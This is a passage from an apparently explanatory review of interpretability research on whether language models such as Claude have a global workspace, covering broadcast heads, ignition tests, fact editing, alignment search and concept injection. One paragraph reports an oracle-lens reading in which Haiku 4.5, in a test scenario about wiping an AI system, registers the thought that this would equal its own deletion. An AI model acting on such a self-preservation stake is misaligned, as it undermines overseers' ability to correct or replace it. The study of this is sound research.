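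- **Faithful copying** measures whether "spider" still resembles "spider" after passing through the head. If the result is closer to the original "spider" vector than to any other word's vector, the head scores 1 for that word. If "spider" comes second it scores 1/2, if third 1/3, and so on. The researchers averaged these scores and allowed for heads that copy everything indiscriminately.

They ranked the heads on each property, took the worse of each head's two ranks, and selected the top 1 per cent. These heads scored far higher than the best heads for any comparison set. One comparison set was the same J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them. The heads must therefore suit these particular directions, not just any set arranged in the same way.

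The researchers tested what the broadcast heads do by setting their output to zero at every token and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Without broadcast heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next word changes | 5% | 2% |
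| Rate of reporting a planted thought (0.54 before removal) | 0.09 | No decline |

For the last result, the researchers had planted the thought in the user's message, so attention heads had to carry it to the reply before Claude could report it. Removing the broadcast heads nearly eliminated these reports but left most next-word predictions unchanged, as expected if the heads mainly carry content that the model uses flexibly.

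But two thirds of the J-lens words remained even at the layers where the loss was greatest. Many of these words may not have come from other positions, since MLP blocks can produce them at the position where they appear, and other heads may have carried some of the rest. In another test, removing the whole J-space made Claude describe its own processing in more mechanical language, and removing only the broadcast heads produced about a third of that change. The broadcast heads are therefore an important route between positions, but not all content has to pass through them.

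It is also uncertain whether any of these heads is a general-purpose broadcaster, since Butlin and his co-authors note that the scores are averages. Suppose one head copies a fifth of all concepts perfectly and scrambles the rest, while another always ranks the right concept fifth. Both would get a copying score of about 0.2, although the first is a specialist and the second a poor generalist. Removing a group of such specialists could have the same effects as removing a few true broadcasters.

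The location of the heads makes it more likely that each carries only a fragment of the J-space. Most are in the first half of the band, where the J-lens vectors occupy fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a single head can carry a larger share of the J-space there, which implies that no single head carries all of it. Breaking down each head's score by concept would show whether the same heads carry countries, numbers and emotions. Removing the heads one at a time while Claude answers questions about each kind of concept would then show whether its answers depend on them.

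### Full stops and line breaks

Since attention heads can fetch content from any earlier token, a model might store it at a few convenient ones. Punctuation is a good candidate because a full stop has little meaning of its own and comes when the model has the whole sentence to summarise. Nanda mentions a case in which Claude used a sentence's full stop to store the information that the sentence expressed grief. In Qwen, the Chinese phrases for "what does it mean" were also most active at paragraph breaks in Wikipedia articles and at line breaks in chats.

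Anthropic found a similar pattern with the oracle lens, a more elaborate method that describes an activation in short phrases instead of single words. One model proposes the phrases, and a second turns each phrase into a direction. The first model is rewarded when a combination of these directions closely matches the activation. At most tokens, the phrases looked like a continuation of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they were often comments on the situation. For example, Haiku 4.5 read a test scenario that included an email about plans to wipe an AI system soon. At the email's timestamp, one of the phrases was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion".

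When the researchers had Haiku continue the text from such points, it produced only ordinary text, such as "2 hours ago" after the timestamp. The method does not treat punctuation differently, so the difference probably comes from Haiku's activations. However, these are selected examples, and the models that produce the phrases could add their own wording.

No single token seems indispensable, even if punctuation often holds summaries. To weaken Qwen's understanding of puns, Nanda's team had to steer it at both the punctuation and several formatting tokens after it. Steering at any one of these had no effect. A model can attend to all earlier tokens, so there is little need to store information at only one of them.

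### A format without its own cells

The layers, neurons and heads respond to a common set of directions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", changing the direction was enough, so they didn't have to find the head or neuron responsible for each answer. In terms of the four meanings of "central", Claude has a shared format and a stage at which that format is most useful, but it doesn't appear to have a central component. The broadcast heads come closest, but much of the J-space remains without them.

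The shared format may not exist in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, whether the model accepted a value depended on the part of the activation outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports essentially the same result for every number of J-lens directions tried, from 5 to 200, so the result was not due to using too few directions.

Where the format exists, its physical basis differs from what global neuronal workspace theory predicts for the brain. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace neurons to be a distinct type, large pyramidal cells with long fibres, so ablating them should selectively disrupt conscious access. Claude has no equivalent population to ablate, because ordinary neurons carry its J-space content along with everything else.

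The way the two systems are wired may explain the difference. A brain needs long fibres to carry signals between areas, and these take up space and use energy, so it may be efficient to reserve certain cells for the purpose. In a transformer, every later layer has access to the residual stream, and any attention head can read from any earlier token, so new information can be made available without a new connection if it is written in a direction that later components can detect.

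Dehaene and Naccache still think the brain probably has dedicated cells, for much the same reason, but they regard the question as open. Recent recordings from prefrontal cortex hint that the brain may also use overlapping directions across shared neurons. If larger recordings confirm this, researchers may have to look for workspace directions instead of workspace neurons.

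## Whether there is a moment at which content becomes available

Content could arrive gradually at a central stage, in a shared format. "France" might affect two neurons at one layer, fifty at the next and thousands a few layers later, without ever crossing a threshold. Global workspace theory predicts a threshold, which content crosses in a sudden step called ignition.

### What ignition predicts

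Suppose a researcher slowly raises the contrast of a picture until people can see it. On a gradual account, the brain's response should grow along with the contrast. Ignition predicts a threshold, below which activity stays local and soon dies out. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, writes the prediction as

P(ignition | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − s₀)))

where s is the strength of the stimulus, s₀ is the threshold, and β determines how steep the curve is. Take a threshold of 0.5. If β is 4, raising s from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability of ignition from 40 to 60 per cent. If β is 40, the same change raises it from 2 to 98 per cent.

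A response can rise steeply and still pass through every value in between, so steepness alone doesn't show a sudden jump. The theory also predicts that, at the threshold, the same picture should cause a full response on some trials and very little on others, as some recordings from human brains suggest. When two interpretations of a stimulus compete, one should suppress the other. On a gradual account, both could survive, each with a strength that reflects the evidence for it.

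Dehaene and Naccache accept that content can vary in intensity once it is in the workspace, as Claude's representations of emotions do. But they think its presence there should be all-or-nothing, and should depend on whether other content has already taken up the limited space.

### Time in a network without a clock

In a transformer, "moment" could mean a layer, a token position or a step in the generated text. If Claude infers "France" 60 per cent of the way through the layers, attention heads in later layers can use the inference at any later token, but the first layer can use it only after Claude has written the word.

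So "France" becomes available to different components at different points, and Dennett's argument about timing suggests that there may be no fact about which point is the real moment of availability. A sudden change along any of these sequences would still give a researcher a reason to choose that point. Nearly all the experiments have looked for such a change across layers, at a single token.

### A blend of two countries

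The most direct test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a word that was partly one country and partly another. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two token embeddings:

e(α) = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

If A is France and B is China, α = 0.3 gives a vector that is 30 per cent France and 70 per cent China. The researchers used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences, varied α from 0 to 1, and recorded the blended token's residual stream at every sampled layer.

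To see how Claude had resolved the blend, they measured where each activation fell on the line between the two pure cases. With h(α) as the activation at a given layer, this projection share is

s = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure China and 1 for pure France. For example, let h(0) = (1, 0) and h(1) = (0, 1), so their difference is (−1, 1), which has a squared length of 2. If a layer responds in proportion to the blend, then h(0.3) = (0.7, 0.3), and the share is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. If the layer has switched to China, h(0.3) might be (0.98, 0.02), and the share is 0.02.

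In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38 per cent of the network's depth, where the supposed workspace begins, it stayed near 0 or 1 and flipped between them as α crossed a threshold. The J-lens results were similar. After the first few layers, it listed the country when the input was unambiguous but neither country for an even blend. By 38 per cent of the depth, it listed a country even for the most ambiguous blends.

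The transition width, which is how much α had to change for the share to go from 10 to 90 per cent, fell steeply between about 21 and 42 per cent of the depth. It was always somewhat smaller in the J-space part of the activation than in the rest, and it reached its minimum earlier there.

For each pair of countries, they then chose the value of α at which the responses were most evenly balanced on average. In early layers, the shares for individual sentences clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, the shares in the J-space part had split into two groups near 0 and 1, while many in the rest of the activation were still near 0.5. In later layers, the shares in both parts had split.

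### How much the blend shows

This is good evidence for a threshold in how Claude responds to the input, but weaker evidence for a switch at a single point in the sequence of layers, because the response sharpened over about a fifth of the network. Many small steps can add up to an all-or-none result that no single layer produces. Suppose each layer turns one country's share, s, into 3s² − 2s³, which leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other share toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Over five layers, a share of 0.4 becomes 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, while a share of 0.6 rises to 0.97.

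Averaging probably doesn't explain the slow sharpening, because the reported width is the median across prompts. If every prompt had sharpened at a single layer, even if that layer differed between prompts, the median would have dropped all at once.

The two groups of responses are also weaker evidence of ignition in Claude than they would be in a brain. A brain can respond differently to identical pictures because its activity always varies slightly. A forward pass gives essentially the same result for the same input, so the variation in this experiment came from using different sentences and countries. If one sentence switches at α = 0.45 and another at α = 0.55, an even blend will produce one share near 1 and one near 0. Steep switches at slightly different thresholds would therefore be expected to produce two groups, so the groups add little evidence of ignition beyond the steepness itself.

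It is also unclear whether Claude loses the information about the rejected country. The residual stream keeps whatever the embedding put there unless a later block cancels it. Suppose the embeddings for France and China are 1 unit apart, and the activations for the two countries are 20 units apart by the middle layers. If the 30 per cent of France in the original blend stayed in the stream unchanged, it would add at most 0.3 / 20 = 0.015 to France's share. The measure would show almost entirely China, even though the original evidence for France was still there. Attention heads at any later token can also read the blend in the first few layers, before it is resolved. A probe for the rejected country, or a question about it, would show whether Claude can still use that information.

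The J-space part of the activation switches earlier than the rest, which fits the idea that the workspace determines which country the rest of the network represents, but the researchers didn't test this by intervening. They could hold the J-space part at its blended value and check whether the rest of the activation still settles on one country.

### Sharp boundaries in routine prediction

Sharp switching also occurs in much smaller models, and in tasks that hardly seem to need a workspace. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer, and moved from one to the other in small steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how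 far the final vector had moved from its starting point:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F stands for all the layers after the first. A network that responded in proportion would give a straight line.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". As Janiak and colleagues moved from the first prompt to the second, the output of the smallest Qwen2 model hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the stretches with little change stable regions. When the two prompts were close in meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

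They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and developed during training, since models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not. The jump didn't come from a single component. Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of the smallest model switched between positive and negative on the way from one prompt to the other, though the output seemed to cross only one boundary.

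Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel between these boundaries and ignition, but the parallel may weaken their case. The difference between "very" and "in" mainly affects which kind of word comes next, and Claude can use such grammatical information without putting a word for it in the J-space. If a network also draws sharp boundaries for routine distinctions, a sharp boundary is not a sign that content has entered a workspace.

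The two experiments measure different things. Janiak and colleagues looked only at the end of the network, where the model chooses a word, whereas Claude's activations represented a specific country well before that. When Janiak and colleagues started from the seventh of 28 layers in one model, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump. We would expect a smoother curve if many layers each sharpen the response a little, because starting later leaves fewer layers to sharpen it.

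### The Ignition Index

Rahbar looked directly for sudden change across layers. The study trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to recover some fact about a sentence, such as whether it was grammatical. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to the classifier's accuracy:

accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here y_min and y_max are the lowest and highest accuracy, and ℓ₀ is the layer where accuracy is halfway between them. The steepness, β, is the Ignition Index. Rahbar averaged it over seven tasks, five of them tests of grammar, and over six levels of damage to the input, from intact sentences to ones with every content word masked.

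The twelve models were nine ordinary transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families, two Mamba models, and Huginn, the looped transformer that Wang and Reid also studied. Mamba models carry information along the text in a running summary and have no attention. The fitted value of β often had no upper limit, so Rahbar capped it at 300, and 23 per cent of the fits reached the cap.

| Models | Average index | Average without capped fits |
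|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformers | 130.0 | 77.2 |
| Huginn, measured across layers | 111.0 | 56.8 |
| Mamba | 68.7 | 36.4 |

Rahbar concludes that attention makes transitions more abrupt, as expected if attention broadcasts information. Shuffling the sentence labels lowered the index from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real information about language. Rahbar had expected Huginn to score highest because it has a loop, but it did not. After that result, a second measurement across Huginn's repeated rounds gave 234.8.

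These numbers deserve little weight. Under Rahbar's formula, accuracy takes 4.39/β layers to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its range. A β of 130 therefore implies a rise over about 0.03 of a layer, and a β of 68.7 implies about 0.06, but the study could measure accuracy only at whole layers. If β instead refers to the network's whole depth, as some of the paper's notation suggests, the rises take up about 3 and 6 per cent of the depth, which is more plausible. Even then, the scores for different types of model overlap. The smaller Mamba model scored higher than the smallest GPT-2 model and much higher than the smallest Pythia.

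More seriously, the index often failed the test closest to ignition. Rahbar predicted that stronger input would produce sharper transitions, but several models scored highest when much or all of the content was masked. Rahbar suggests that weak information either gets through at a single layer or doesn't get through at all. But the capped fits were most common in those conditions, where classifier accuracy was close to chance, so noise is a simpler explanation.

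Like any probe, the index also can't show whether the rest of the network uses the information. Rahbar acknowledges this and proposes removing the information at the transition layer to see what fails.

### Telling ignition from classification

A network that recognises words has to treat slightly different inputs as the same word, so it will probably have thresholds whether or not it has a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues mention one other hint of all-or-none entry. In the second half of the supposed workspace, features aligned with the J-space are active less often but more strongly than other features. This also fits ordinary recognition, since a feature for France would be active only when France comes up.

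A useful control would be to blend words that differ only in a routine way, such as "dog" and "dogs" in a sentence where the difference affects only the next verb. If this blend switched just as sharply, at the same depth and mostly outside the J-space, the switch between countries would look like ordinary classification.

Another control would keep the blend of France and China and change the task. Claude could name the country's capital in one condition and count the words in the sentence in the other. A sharper or earlier switch when the task depended on the country would be evidence of selective entry. If the blend settled the same way in both conditions, Claude would only be working out which word it had read.

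Researchers could also ask about the country's capital, language and currency at each value of α. If availability is the sum of separate local effects, the capital might change from Beijing to Paris at α = 0.4 and the currency from yuan to euro at α = 0.6. If the country enters a common store, all the answers should change at the same α. They would also change together if Claude identified the word before any of these processes used it, so this test is informative only alongside the other two tests.

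### The missing loop

Ignition in the brain depends on feedback from higher areas, and a transformer has no such feedback within a forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference and say that a transformer only reacts to input and has no self-driven activity.

They also suggest that the network's depth might make up for its lack of feedback. Gurnee and colleagues argue more precisely that a network without loops can do anything a looped one does, up to as many steps as it has layers. A looped network is equivalent to a stack of layers that all have the same weights. In the example above, five layers that each turn s into 3s² − 2s³ give the same result as one such layer run five times in a loop.

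Some neuroscientists hold that a single sweep of activity through the brain never makes a stimulus conscious, however far it spreads. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the main evidence for this view is that conscious perception takes longer than one sweep. But perception may just need more steps than one sweep provides, and stacked layers could supply those steps as well as a loop could. The early layers in which Claude's response to a blend becomes sharper might be supplying them.

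Processing through successive layers is a convincing substitute for the part of ignition that amplifies one interpretation over another, but not for the feedback to earlier stages. Content that forms later in the network also has fewer layers left to affect at that token, only a tenth of them if it first forms 90 per cent of the way through.

The other reply is that generated text feeds back into the model, so the model can continue a line of thought for as long as it keeps writing. This feedback carries little information. Qwen2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the 7-billion-parameter version of the model keeps 3,584 numbers at each position and layer. Attention can recover much of the rest from earlier tokens, but it can't bring results from late layers back to early ones. Gurnee and colleagues accept that this is a severe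 limit compared with the brain, which can hold and develop a thought without putting it into words.

### Holding content over a gap

Content should also last after ignition. Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing this with a version of trace conditioning, in which an animal or a person learns that one stimulus predicts another. Learning can happen without awareness if the two stimuli overlap in time, but if a second or two separates them, the learner apparently has to be conscious of the first to connect it with the second.

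The version for Claude used sequences that began with "violin" and ended with "river". Ablating the J-space impaired the prediction only across a gap. Dehaene and Naccache describe the results as preliminary and give no figures.

The result matches the human pattern, but the explanation may be different. People have to keep the first stimulus in mind during the gap, whereas Claude can leave "violin" where it is and use an attention head to retrieve it when needed. The ablation might have damaged this retrieval, or Claude's ability to tell which earlier word mattered, without disrupting anything Claude was holding in the meantime. Blocking attention from the end of the sequence to "violin" would help separate these possibilities. If Claude could still predict "river", the information must have reached the end through the words in between.

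### A picture at graded contrast

Dehaene and Naccache have proposed a test they consider decisive, but it has not yet been run. A model that accepts images would be shown the same picture at many levels of contrast. Responses in the early layers should grow steadily with contrast, while the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold. This would test whether a faint picture enters the J-space at all. The experiment with blended countries could not test that because some country was always present at full strength, so it tested only which country would dominate the J-space.

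Another test is whether responses at the threshold fall into two groups across repeated runs. A forward pass gives the same response to the same picture, so researchers would have to add a little random noise to the picture each time. They would also need to measure a routine visual property in the same way for comparison, because a network could have a threshold for recognising any object.

Another prediction would distinguish a limited workspace from ordinary recognition. If entry to the J-space depends on available capacity, a picture should need more contrast to enter when Claude is also doing another task, but the response in the early layers should stay the same. Mental arithmetic is the obvious task to use, since it kept thoughts of citrus fruit out of the J-space at the same token.

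## How to study a change of state that is spread across a network

When Claude resolved a blend of two countries into one, its response sharpened over about a fifth of the network, and no single layer made the change. A researcher who examines one site at a time can easily miss such a change or attribute it to the wrong place, as two very small networks show.

### Backups and combinations

In the first network, a and b are both 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other keeps it at 1. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Anyone who ablated the two sites only separately would conclude that neither matters. This is redundancy, and self-repair suggests that language models have a good deal of it.

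In the second network, a and b are independent random bits, and the output is a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing only a leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, since b could be either. So a alone carries 0 bits of information about the output, and so does b, but together they determine it and carry 1 bit. Information that a and b carry only together is called synergy.

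If a and b in the first network are always copies of the same bit, a probe on either one predicts the output perfectly, but ablating either one doesn't change the output. In the XOR network, a probe on a does no better than chance, even though setting a to 0 changes the output half the time. When a probe and an ablation give different results for a site, the information may be copied across several sites or present only in their combination.

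### Where a fact is and where to change it

Researchers met this problem when they tried to edit facts in language models. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of patching used to look for where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the building's name cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the probability returned. Meng's team had found that, on average, restoring activations in fairly early MLP layers had the largest effect. Their editing method, ROME, therefore changes a fact by altering the weights of one such layer.

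ROME edits facts successfully, which seemed to confirm that the facts are stored in the layers it edits. Hase and colleagues tested this for each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people normally edit, yet editing those usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers tracing results and edit success were hardly related. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

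Edits succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, so most of that 94.7 per cent probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. This doesn't support the original assumption, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence of where the fact was. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task that closely matched tracing, using the same noise and the same correct answer. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

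Later studies made a successful edit at a chosen site look like even weaker evidence that the behavior is located there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an experiment that had located truthfulness in 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. With the original editing method, changing those 16 heads made the model more truthful, and changing random heads mostly didn't. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the original 16. They also tested 24 single heads chosen at random. Editing any one of five of these could make the model about as truthful as retraining all the heads, and none of the five had stood out when the researchers probed for truthfulness.

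ROME may not remove the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used models edited to output, for example, that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They trained a single mask that deletes between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the edited layer's weights, depending on the model and method. For edits not used to train the mask, it made the old fact rank above the new one again in 68 to 82 per cent of cases. The edit seems to add a very strong signal that later attention heads focus on, so the original fact stays in the network but no longer reaches the output. This would explain why related facts usually don't change after an edit. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, the editing success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

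Results are clearer when a network is designed with a memory store. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose memory is made of separately addressable parts. When a network recalled a given fact, one part carried 93 to 98 per cent of the weight, and changing a different part left recall intact. The network used the same part again when the fact was one step of a two-step question. So localisation and editing can agree when a fact is stored in one place.

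Replacing "France" with "China" in Claude is also an edit, but Wang and Veitch's objection applies to it less than to most edits, because the researchers fixed the directions beforehand instead of searching for the change that would best produce "Beijing".

### Patching many sites together

The simplest remedy for redundancy is to change several sites at once and compare the result with the separate changes. Let E(S) be the change in the output when researchers patch the sites in set S. Then

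interaction(a, b) = E({a, b}) − E({a}) − E({b})

If two sites contribute independently, the interaction is 0. In the network with the backup copy, removing either site changes the output by 0 and removing both changes it by −1, so the interaction is −1. In the XOR network with both bits at 1, the output starts at 0. Removing either bit raises it to 1, but removing both leaves it at 0, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Nanda's team saw a similar effect in Qwen, where steering weakened the model's understanding of puns only when applied to both the punctuation and the formatting tokens after it.

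Researchers can also patch a path, changing only what one component receives from another, or hold a path fixed while they change everything else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the second method in an experiment with planted thoughts. Claude rarely reported a concept when only the part outside the J-space was planted, and almost never did when the concept's J-space coordinates were also held at their ordinary values. This restriction had to cover every layer, because otherwise a later layer could have written the concept back into the J-space. Unlike the swap experiments, this one left no old concept in the J-space to compete with the new one, but there were few reports to explain.

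The main weakness of joint patching is the number of combinations. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million groups of three, so researchers need a hypothesis about which heads work together. Large patches also prove little by themselves. Replacing a whole layer's activations at every token with those from another prompt will always make the output match the other prompt, however the network works. Any joint patch therefore needs a control of the same size, such as the randomly chosen heads from the same layers that Anthropic used when it removed Claude's broadcast heads.

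### Searching for directions that carry a variable

When researchers don't know which directions to patch, they can look for them with distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They first write down a simple algorithm that the network might be using, with named variables such as "the country in question". They then search for a set of directions that behaves like one of these variables. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), the reason for working with directions is that patching individual neurons assumes a variable has a set of neurons to itself, while real representations often overlap.

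Geiger and colleagues use a network with two neurons that decides whether p and q are both true (1 for true, 0 for false):

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if the values of its two neurons, h₁ and h₂, add up to more than 1.8. When p and q are both 1, the values are 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the output is "true". When p is 0 and q is 1, the values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is "false". Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron stores p and copies its value from the first case into the second. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false", although changing p to 1 should have made it "true". The researcher might conclude that the network doesn't represent p.

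But the two neurons are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives one coordinate equal to p and another equal to q. If the researcher replaces the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the answer changes to "true", as the algorithm predicts. In a real network the rotation is unknown, so the search for it starts with an arbitrary one. The search repeatedly copies some of the rotated coordinates from one input's run into another's, compares the answer with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the errors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as patching in a transformed basis. A later version of the search, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions a variable needs, which researchers previously had to find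 by hand.

In one test, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs had the same relation (both equal or both unequal). The search found separate directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", and patching them gave the predicted answer every time. In a second test, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. Patching again worked every time, but the apparent representation of "dog implies mammal" consisted of separate representations of the two words. Patching can therefore work every time even when the network stores the parts of a variable separately and combines them later.

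A more basic weakness is that a flexible enough search will find a variable in any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformation can be any reversible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments on a task about which person in a sentence receives something, the transformations reached 100 per cent accuracy even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Restricting the search to rotations avoids the problem, but only by assuming that networks store variables along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some variables aren't stored that way. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and judge the claim by how much better the search does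 on the trained one.

### Graphs of features that span layers

Researchers need an algorithm to test before they can use distributed alignment search. When they don't have one, attribution graphs can help by mapping how a model reached its answer to a single prompt. To make a graph, researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks made of interpretable features. In the version best suited to spread-out changes, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to every later one. A concept that twenty layers keep adding to the stream can then count as one feature instead of twenty.

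The researchers hold the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. If the "spider" feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to the "eight" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. Tracing the largest contributions back from the answer gives a graph of the features that mattered most at each token.

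*SCAN* (2026) used attribution graphs to look for facts in the models Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Across 1,000 facts, about half of the important nodes were at the last token of the prompt, and they were most common in two separate bands of layers, one shallow and one middle-to-late. This fits better with Geva and colleagues' finding that one stage gathers facts and a later one retrieves the fact the model needs than with the idea that a fact has a single location. *SCAN* then edited the components that the graphs identified, and after 1,000 successive edits it did better than rival methods on nearly every measure. That is encouraging for attribution graphs, but given Wang and Veitch's results, the most useful next test would be to compare these edits with equally good edits at other components.

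The main weakness is that the graph describes a substitute for the model, which never matches it exactly. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another, which is a large omission for anyone studying how content spreads through a text. Redundancy can also be hard to see. If a feature activates whenever a + b exceeds 0.5, and a and b are both 1, the graph shows two contributions of 1. It doesn't show that either would have been enough, so researchers still have to remove them separately and together.

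### Separating shared from combined information

The two toy networks differ in the kind of information their parts carry. Partial information decomposition puts numbers on this difference. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend it as a standard test of whether a system is more than the sum of its parts. Let I(a, b; Y) be the information, in bits, that a and b together carry about a target Y. The method divides it into four amounts:

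I(a, b; Y) = redundant + unique to a + unique to b + synergistic

The information in a alone is the redundant amount plus what is unique to a, and similarly for b. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule. A common one sets the redundant amount to the smaller of the information in a alone and the information in b alone. If a and b are copies of the same random bit, each carries 1 bit and so does the pair, so all the information is redundant. For XOR, each part carries 0 bits and the pair carries 1, so all the information is synergistic.

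Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied the method to Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Each model wrote 100-token answers to six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to comforting someone after a loss. At every token, the researchers measured each attention head's activity by the length of its output vector. For the DeepSeek model, they measured larger modules called experts instead. For every pair of heads, they then calculated how well the pair's current activity predicted its activity at the next token, separating the predictive information available from either head alone from the information available only from both together.

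Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers mostly redundant. The researchers, who again include Rosas, call the middle group a synergistic core and compare it to brain regions associated with a global workspace. In the model Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced performance on mathematics problems much more than adding noise to random heads. Disturbing the redundant heads did the least harm. In a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning also helped more when it changed only the more synergistic half of the heads, but ordinary training on worked examples showed no such difference.

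These results make it likely that the middle layers combine information in a way that difficult problems depend on. They are weaker evidence of a workspace. The length of a head's output shows how active the head is but not what information it carries, and the analysis left out the MLP blocks. Broadcasting also tends to create redundancy, because it sends the same information to many places. Synergy fits better with the step before broadcasting, in which a system combines several pieces of information. Repeating the noise test with random heads from the same layers would show whether the effect depends on synergy or just on being in the middle layers.

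The method's weakness is that its results depend heavily on the researcher's choices. Riedl and Rosas accept that no rule for redundancy is best in every case. Suppose a and b are unrelated random bits and the target is the pair of them. The common rule finds 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the bits have nothing in common and neither part of the target requires combining them. The measure Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe gives the same odd answer. The full calculation also becomes unmanageable with six or more parts. The study therefore used pairs, so its results would not show a combination of three heads that no pair reveals.

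### Following a small push

Another approach is to disturb a network in one place and watch where the disturbance goes. Researchers run the same prompt twice, once normally and once with a vector v added at certain tokens and a certain layer, then subtract the two sets of activations at every later layer and position. The differences show how far the push has spread. To see how much of the original push remains at layer ℓ, they calculate

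remaining push = (h′_ℓ − h_ℓ) · v / ‖v‖

where h′ is the disturbed activation and h the normal one. If v has a length of 1 and the researchers add six times v, the result starts at 6. If later layers cancel half of it, the result drops to 3.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study whether Llama 3.1 8B can tell that someone has injected a concept into its activations. The model seemed to succeed only because the injection raised the score of "yes" for every question. With a strong injection at the first layer, its yes-or-no answers were right 97 per cent of the time, after a correction for its usual preference for "no". But the same injection increased its tendency to say "yes" by the same amount when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

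Harder questions gave better evidence. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 10 per cent. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83 per cent accuracy. A general preference for "yes" can't produce either result. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the concept was injected after the first few layers.

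To find out why, they injected a concept at layer 2 in one of five sentences and checked which sentence gained the most attention from the end of the prompt. At the next layer, the right sentence gained the most attention in all 32 heads every time. In layers 20 to 31, this happened 37 per cent of the time on average, still above the 20 per cent expected by chance. The answer took much longer to form. The logit lens showed the right answer 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. Meanwhile, the residual stream was gradually returning to its normal state. On this explanation, an early injection leaves attention heads enough time to carry the signal to the end of the prompt and later layers enough time to turn it into an answer, while a late injection doesn't.

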